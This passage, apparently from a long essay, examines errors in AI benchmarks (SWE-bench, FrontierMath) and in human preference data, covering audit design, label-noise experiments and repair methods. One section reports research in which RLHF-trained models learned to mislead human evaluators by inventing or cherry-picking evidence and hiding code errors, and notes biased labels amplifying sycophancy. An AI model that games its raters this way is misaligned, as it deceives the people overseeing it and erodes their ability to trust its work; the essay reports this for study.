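The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI re-checked. It chose them because its model kept failing them, and faulty tests are one reason for failing, so the figure can't be extended to the whole set. About 82 problems were flawed, or 16.4% of the 500. The error rate of the whole set is at least that high, since nobody re-checked the other 362. Some of those may have tests that are too easy to pass, a fault that a sample of failed problems would almost never reveal.

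A pass doesn't prove that a problem is sound, either. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's reasoning included a feature that the tests required but the description left out, and the model had learned of it from the software's release notes. Audits that start from a model's failures will miss more flawed problems as models learn more of the published solutions.

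The original expert review failed even though it used three independent reviewers, who probably all missed the problem for the same reason. It is hard to tell that a test is too strict from the one repair that passes it, and much easier after seeing dozens of other attempts fail, so adding more reviewers of the same kind might not have helped much.

OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro, a newer test it had recommended. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that flagged 286 of the test's 731 tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times and a researcher made the final judgement, counting 200 broken tasks. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming an opinion before seeing the filter's analysis, and counted 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the whole test is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

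Having two sets of auditors doesn't help estimate how many errors the filter missed, because both examined only the tasks it had flagged. The 30% estimate treats the other 445 tasks as sound. If 10% of those were also broken, the engineers' total would rise from 34% to 40%. OpenAI could have estimated the share of broken tasks among them by adding a random sample of about 100 unflagged tasks to the engineers' review without telling them which ones they were.

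The two groups differed most over tests that let incomplete repairs pass. This was the label engineers chose most often on 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. These faults are easy to miss because nothing visibly goes wrong when an incomplete repair passes.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist hours, and the hardest take days. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) explain in *FrontierMath* that expert mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity. Epoch AI then had a random sample reviewed again, and about one problem in 20 needed correction. Because this sample was random, it was better designed than the one in the SWE-bench Verified audit.

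Epoch AI's estimate of the error rate in FrontierMath was still far too low. Its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gave the original estimate as 7%, said that the group knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems, and assumed 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people had checked them, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reported errors in 42%. The error rate was 43% in the main set and 38% in Tier 4, which contains the most difficult problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) called the errors "small but critical". Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338.

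If 42% of the problems were also wrong in 2024, the second reviewers found only about 12% of the errors. The comparison is imprecise, because Epoch AI added problems in between and the later audit may have applied a stricter standard, but these differences could not plausibly explain most of the gap between 5% and 42%. The second review failed because its sensitivity was low, which a larger random sample would not have fixed. The reviewers probably read through the writer's solution instead of spending days solving the problem themselves, and it is easy to miss a small mistake in a long solution that way.

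Correcting the estimate at the time would have required knowing what share of errors the reviewers caught. Giving them a few problems with known errors would have been an easy way to find out.

### Who audits, and who pays

Nearly everyone who carried out these re-checks had some stake in the result. FutureHouse builds research agents and used one as an auditor. Alibaba and OpenAI develop models that the tests score, and a developer benefits if its model's failures are attributed to errors in the test. Epoch AI was checking its own product, FrontierMath. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the FrontierMath questions, and according to the 2024 announcement it has access to all the statements and all but 50 of the solutions.

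A finding can be true even when the auditor has a stake in it. Epoch AI published an error rate several times its earlier estimate, and OpenAI withdrew its own advice. Outsiders can also check an audit if its evidence is public, which is more useful than a statement of independence. Zhai and colleagues, for example, released a record for each question, showing what was wrong and what they changed.

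Audits of training data usually stay private, so the auditor's incentives matter more than they would if the results were published. An auditor who is paid by the vendor and hopes for another contract has a reason to pass doubtful items. The client should hire the auditor, pay a fixed fee, and decide on any further work before seeing the result. A bonus for each error found would encourage needless rejections.

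If a client can refuse to pay for rejected data, an auditor on its staff has a reason to find fault, and the contractors may end up bearing the cost. The contract should let either side send disputed items to a third party, and the side that turns out to be wrong should pay the fee.

A vendor that knows which items the auditors will check can give those to its best people. If it corrects a sample of 300 until only 2% are wrong, while 10% of the remaining items are wrong, the client can detect this by drawing another 300 from the rest without telling the vendor. The second sample would contain about 30 errors and the first only six, a difference far too large to be explained by chance. Vendors can also prepare whole batches, such as by assigning experienced writers to the first deliveries of a project, when they expect the closest inspection. Auditors should keep checking at random dates until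 the project ends.

Audit results most often mislead when a client reads the pass rate as the share of correct items, which can happen without any dishonesty. If a vendor reports that 98% of its items passed, the client may conclude that 2% are wrong. But if the auditors catch 90% of errors and raise no false alarms, the actual error rate is 2.2%. If they catch only 20% of errors, it is 10%, and if they catch 12%, as the FrontierMath figures suggest, it is about 17%. A client given a pass rate should ask how many known errors the auditors were given and how many they found.

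## Judging the effect on the trained model and repairing the data

Two datasets with the same error rate can produce very different models, because random errors mostly weaken what a model learns, while errors with a pattern teach it something false. A client deciding what to repair therefore needs to know whether the errors are random or follow a pattern, as well as how many there are.

### Random errors and errors with a pattern

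Suppose a share p of careful raters would prefer answer B to answer A, and misclicks reverse a random share r of all comparisons. Some votes for B become votes for A and some go the other way, so the share of votes for B in the data is:

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = (1 − 2r)p + r

If p is 80% and r is 20%, B gets 68% of the votes. B still wins, but its lead under the Bradley–Terry formula shrinks from 1.39 points to 0.75. Random flips can't put A ahead unless they affect more than half the comparisons, but the client now needs nearly four times as many comparisons to be equally sure that B is the favourite.

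Random flips also shrink strong preferences the most. If 99% of raters would choose B because A is dangerous, randomly flipping 20% of the labels cuts B's lead from 4.6 points to 1.35. The danger then counts for less than twice as much as an ordinary 80% preference, instead of more than three times.

Now suppose there are no misclicks, but a confident tone sways the raters. Whenever they would have chosen the less confident answer, they switch to the more confident one 40% of the time. The better answer is the more confident one in half the pairs. Exactly 20% of the labels are wrong again, but the votes for the better answer look quite different:

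| | Better answer sounds more confident | Better answer sounds less confident |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 80% | 80% |
| 20% flipped at random | 68% | 68% |
| 20% flipped towards confidence | 88% | 48% |

A reward model that fits the last row gives an answer 0.96 points for being better and 1.04 points for sounding confident. During reinforcement learning, the language model gets more reward for sounding confident than for being right, and sounding confident is probably easier to learn. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters would only make these wrong estimates more precise.

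An auditor would report a 20% error rate in both cases, but can tell them apart by checking which answer each wrong label favours. If the errors are random, about half the wrong labels should favour the more confident answer. Chance would produce 22 or more out of 30 less than 1% of the time, so it is an unlikely explanation for such a result. The auditor can check for length, flattery and formatting in the same way with almost no extra work.

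### Experiments with added noise

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed labels in HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset with about 160,000 training comparisons of chatbot answers. Wu trained two kinds of reward model, one with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and one with 2 billion, on data with 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels reversed. The average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers halved with about 16% of labels reversed for the small model and about 33% for the large one. These results are roughly in line with the formula above, which puts the halfway point at 22% for an 80% preference.

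Accuracy, the share of test pairs that a reward model puts in the recorded order, hardly changed. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the small model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and its accuracy stayed above 61% with up to 30% reversed. A client who checks only accuracy could easily miss the damage.

The original labels already contained many errors. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong. Wu cites 63% agreement between the dataset's annotators and researchers. If every disagreement were an error and both groups erred equally often, each would be wrong about a quarter of the time. Many of the disagreements are presumably matters of taste, so the true error rate is unknown. If it was a quarter, reversing a random 20% of the labels would have raised it to 35%.

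Errors on close calls did the most harm. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the small model disagreed with its undamaged counterpart on 40% of test pairs. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps produced disagreement on only 23%. This is a problem for a tiered pipeline, because raters and reviewers err most on items that are hard to judge.

Even random errors, which didn't favour long answers, made the models rely more on length. In the small model, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed. Perhaps length is easier to learn than quality, so label errors interfere less with learning it.

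Wu then tested whether the damaged reward models could still pick good answers. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote up to 64 answers, a damaged reward model selected the one it scored highest, and the undamaged reward model graded that answer. With half the labels reversed, the selected answers were no better than random picks. Yet the damaged model's top score kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady improvement. The undamaged model's grades were imperfect, because it had been trained on the same noisy dataset.

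In other experiments, errors did less harm. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing half the labels with random ones lowered a reward model's average accuracy on a standard test from 84.3% to 75.7%. Replacing a label at random is milder than reversing it, because the random label is sometimes right. Accuracy fell least on safety questions, probably because the right choice was clearer. Shifting ratings slightly up or down the scale did little harm, leaving accuracy between 80.8% and 84.6%. A client therefore has little reason to pay to repair small differences between adjacent ratings.

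Accuracy on test pairs can rise as labels get worse. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) added noise to labels that recorded which of two preferences was stronger. One version of its method became slightly more accurate, but its answers won fewer comparisons when the labels were completely random.

### When training exploits the raters' blind spots

All these experiments changed the labels artificially. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of training a model on the kinds of judgement that people really make. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People judged the models' work before and after reinforcement learning, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

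For the passages, one reward model learned from general human preferences between chatbot answers and another from people's judgements of similar question-answering arguments. For the programs, the researchers rewarded any that passed the two simplest tests available, because they had noticed that their evaluators usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' work, but the work was hardly more correct. People also became worse at spotting errors. With the reward model built for the passages, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% before training to 65% afterwards. The model trained this way learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence for its answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

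This affects the next round of data collection, because contractors will judge answers from the newly trained model. If reviewers' catch rate fell from 59% to 35%, as it did for these evaluators, a project where 20% of items are wrong before review would have 13% wrong afterward instead of 8.2%, even if reviewers introduced no new errors. A catch rate measured on an old model's answers may therefore overstate the rate for a new model's answers.

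The models were small and are now old, and evaluators with more time might have done better. But later research supports the concern. Wu cites a 2026 analysis by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, who found that biased preference labels can lead training to amplify sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

### Correcting for errors during training

If errors are random and their rate is known, the client can reverse the formula:

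true preference = (observed preference − r) / (1 − 2r)

This gives back the original 80% when the observed preference is 68% and the flip rate is 20%. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) describes training methods that similarly allow for flipped labels. One is rDPO, a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

The correction fails when errors have a pattern. For the raters who favour confidence, it would turn 48% into 47%, which is further from the truth, and 88% into an impossible 113%. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead estimates a separate flip rate for each pair from its content. That is more realistic, but the labels alone may not let an algorithm distinguish a widespread bias from a genuine preference.

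*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) suggests that correcting for label errors during training can't replace better data. Yeh and Li trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on four preference datasets, using several training methods. On the original data, rDPO, which corrects for label errors, scored lower than ordinary DPO on all four. Removing suspect items improved rDPO's results on all four. Different settings might have helped rDPO, but a client shouldn't count on a training method to make up for a bad batch of data.

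### Why outsiders can seldom blame a vendor

When a chatbot gives dangerous advice about warfarin, the cause could be a bad batch of ratings, the text the model was first trained on, or a reward model that generalized incorrectly from good ratings. The developer may have bought data from several vendors, filtered it and mixed it with AI-generated examples. Outsiders rarely know what any one vendor supplied.

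Even a very poor vendor may hardly affect the overall error rate. If a vendor supplies 5% of the comparisons and gets 30% of them wrong, while the others get 10% wrong, the overall rate is 11%. The effect could still be large in a specialist subject where that vendor did most of the work, but only the developer can see where its labels went.

A client's decision to leave a vendor is also weak evidence about quality. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) reports that, days after Meta invested billions of dollars in Scale AI and hired its founder, OpenAI confirmed it was phasing out its work with Scale. OpenAI said it had already been winding the work down and that Scale had met only a small fraction of its data needs.

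The developer can test its suspicions by training the model again without the vendor's data. Outsiders can't do this, and companies have little reason to publish the result. Harvey and colleagues note that even with public datasets, practitioners regularly find wrong labels but generally don't document or publish them.

### Tracing a fault to its source

If the client finds that its model too often approves of risky drug combinations, the client should start with the comparisons about medicines. It should have specialists judge a random sample of 200 without seeing the delivered labels, then sort the wrong labels by writer, reviewer, guideline version and date.

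If 40 of the 200 items are wrong, the overall error rate is 20%. If 30 of those errors are among the 60 items rated under one version of the guidelines, half the items under that version are wrong, compared with 7% of the rest. The client should correct the rule and check everything rated under it, including items on other subjects. If the errors follow one reviewer across several versions, the client should check that reviewer's changes and approvals instead.

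Some groups will look bad by chance, so the client should confirm any pattern on a fresh sample before acting on it.

The fault may also lie in the software. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset of rated chatbot answers. Finding the bug took months and required inspection by hand. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half the examples. The client should therefore compare some of the delivered labels with the vendor's original record of what each rater saw and clicked.

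Asking raters about their old choices is a poor way to find swapped labels. Wu had 50 people on Prolific choose between pairs of chatbot answers and explain some of their choices. In 200 cases, the software presented the answer they had rejected as their choice. They objected in only 9% of cases. One person had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the factually wrong alternative as specific and accurate. Raters may defend a recorded rating they didn't make, so the vendor should show them both answers again and ask for a new choice.

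### Removing workers or removing items

Once the client has traced the errors to a person, it has to decide whether to discard all of that person's work. For comparisons with random errors, a label that is wrong with probability r provides roughly (1 − 2r)² as much information as a correct one. If a writer gets 39% of comparisons wrong, 100 of them are worth about five correct labels, so the client loses almost nothing by removing them. At an error rate of 20%, 100 labels are worth about 36 correct ones, and it may be better to keep them and give them less weight. If a writer is unreliable only on medicine, the client should remove only that writer's medical items.

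Written answers are different, because a good answer is just as useful if its writer also produced bad ones. If 61% of a writer's answers are sound, and checking one takes 20 minutes at $50 an hour, the client pays about $27 for each sound answer it recovers. A new answer that takes an hour to write at the same rate costs $50 before review.

Removing annotators can be expensive. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) paid 41 crowdworkers who reported expertise in English to decide whether "they" in Reddit comments was plural, generic or a reference to one specific person. Hartmann removed 23 of them, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33.

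Most of the people Hartmann discarded had not failed an attention check. The study pooled the crowdworkers with seven local students, removed anyone who did worse than chance on the few comments that required reading the surrounding discussion, and kept the more accurate half of the rest. The final 20 included only two students, although the students had averaged 80.8% accuracy.

The selected annotators averaged 78.5% accuracy, compared with 68.5% for all the crowdworkers. Part of that gain must be luck, because Hartmann selected them and measured their accuracy on the same comments. At those rates, filtering raised the cost of 100 correct labels from about $60 to about $119. The students cost about $85, so unfiltered crowdworkers were cheapest, though a client would not know which of their labels were correct.

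Combining the answers worked better than relying on selected individuals. A majority vote among all 48 crowdworkers and students was right 86.2% of the time, and it used labels that Hartmann had already paid for. A vote among only the selected people might have done even better. When several people have answered each item, a client should see what a vote or the Dawid–Skene method can recover before discarding anyone's work.

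### Flipping, removing or relabelling

When errors are scattered across many people, the client needs a way to find them item by item. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) used four language models to recheck 640 labels from four datasets that record whether one text is factually consistent with another. They gave each model four differently worded prompts and averaged the probabilities. Where the models disagreed with the original label, two experts independently judged the item without seeing the label or the models' answer.

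The experts found errors in 6% to 21% of the labels, depending on the dataset. These are minimum figures, because nobody rechecked labels that the models agreed with. Labels that the models disagreed with were wrong 28% to 62% of the time, and over two thirds of the time when the models were more than 95% confident.

A client should relabel the most suspect items first, because each error then costs less to find. If 10% of 50,000 labels are wrong, having a specialist relabel everything at $9 an item would cost $450,000, or $90 for each error found. If two thirds of the most suspect items are wrong, each error among them costs $13.50 to find. The client can work down the list until finding another error costs more than it is worth. It should also relabel a small random sample of the rest, since models will miss errors that they and the raters both make.

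If the client can't afford specialists, it can remove suspect items or flip their labels automatically. Findings conflict on which is better. Yeh and Li compared 13 cleaning methods by retraining models on the cleaned data. The method with the highest average score on all four datasets removed any pair for which most of six existing reward models scored the rejected answer above the chosen one. Flipping the labels of those pairs made the model worse than no cleaning on three of the four datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the model scored 6.3 without cleaning, 8.5 after removal and 3.2 after flipping.

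When Yeh and Li read 50 of the items that this method had flagged in another dataset, they found many vague prompts and requests that lacked necessary information. Neither answer to such a prompt is likely to be good, so reversing the label can't help. Yeh and Li recommend removing about 20–30% of the data, but their results varied. With one method, removing data lowered the average score on UltraFeedback at every amount they tried. Because a reward model produced these average scores, they may have favoured cleaning methods based on reward models, although the best method also did well in a separate comparison by GPT-4o.

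Flipping labels worked better in other studies. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped the labels that a model disputed, which were 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in a set of summaries. The retrained models improved more than models trained on the original labels. Nahum and colleagues also found that flipping worked better than removal when their models were very confident. Each label in their data was either right or wrong, so a wrong one had an obvious correction.

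Whether to flip or remove the flagged labels should depend on how many are really wrong. If two thirds are wrong, flipping them all leaves a third wrong, and each flipped label is worth only about a ninth of a correct one, so removing them is safer. If 95% are wrong, flipping leaves only 5% wrong and keeps nearly all the data. The client can find out which case applies by having specialists check 100 flagged items first. On questions of taste, the client should do neither, because removing every label that conflicts with a model's output also removes the labels of people whose preferences differ from the model's.

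Repairing labels doesn't prevent new errors. Harvey and colleagues argue that correcting errors at scale requires changing the annotation process, so the client should fix the guideline, training or software fault before buying the next batch.

### Testing the repair

The client should train one model on the original data and one on the repaired data, with the same settings, and repeat both runs several times with different random starting points. If the repair removed 5,000 items, the client should also train a model on the original data with 5,000 items removed at random. Nahum and colleagues used this kind of control and found that changing random labels generally didn't help, while changing labels that conflicted with the models' confident predictions improved results by up to 4%.

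Specialists should work out the answers to the test questions without seeing the old labels, because a model that has learned the mistakes in those labels will score well against them. About 900 questions per model are enough for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 80% to 85% correct. Some questions should target the original fault, such as errors about drug combinations, and others should cover subjects that the repair didn't touch. Specialists should also have time to look things up, because if they rate answers quickly, they may favor whichever model has become more persuasive.

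If the model still approves of dangerous drug combinations after retraining, the client may have missed some of the bad labels, or the ratings may not have been the cause. Before buying more relabelling, the client should retrain the model once more without any of the medical comparisons. If the fault remains, those comparisons probably didn't cause it.
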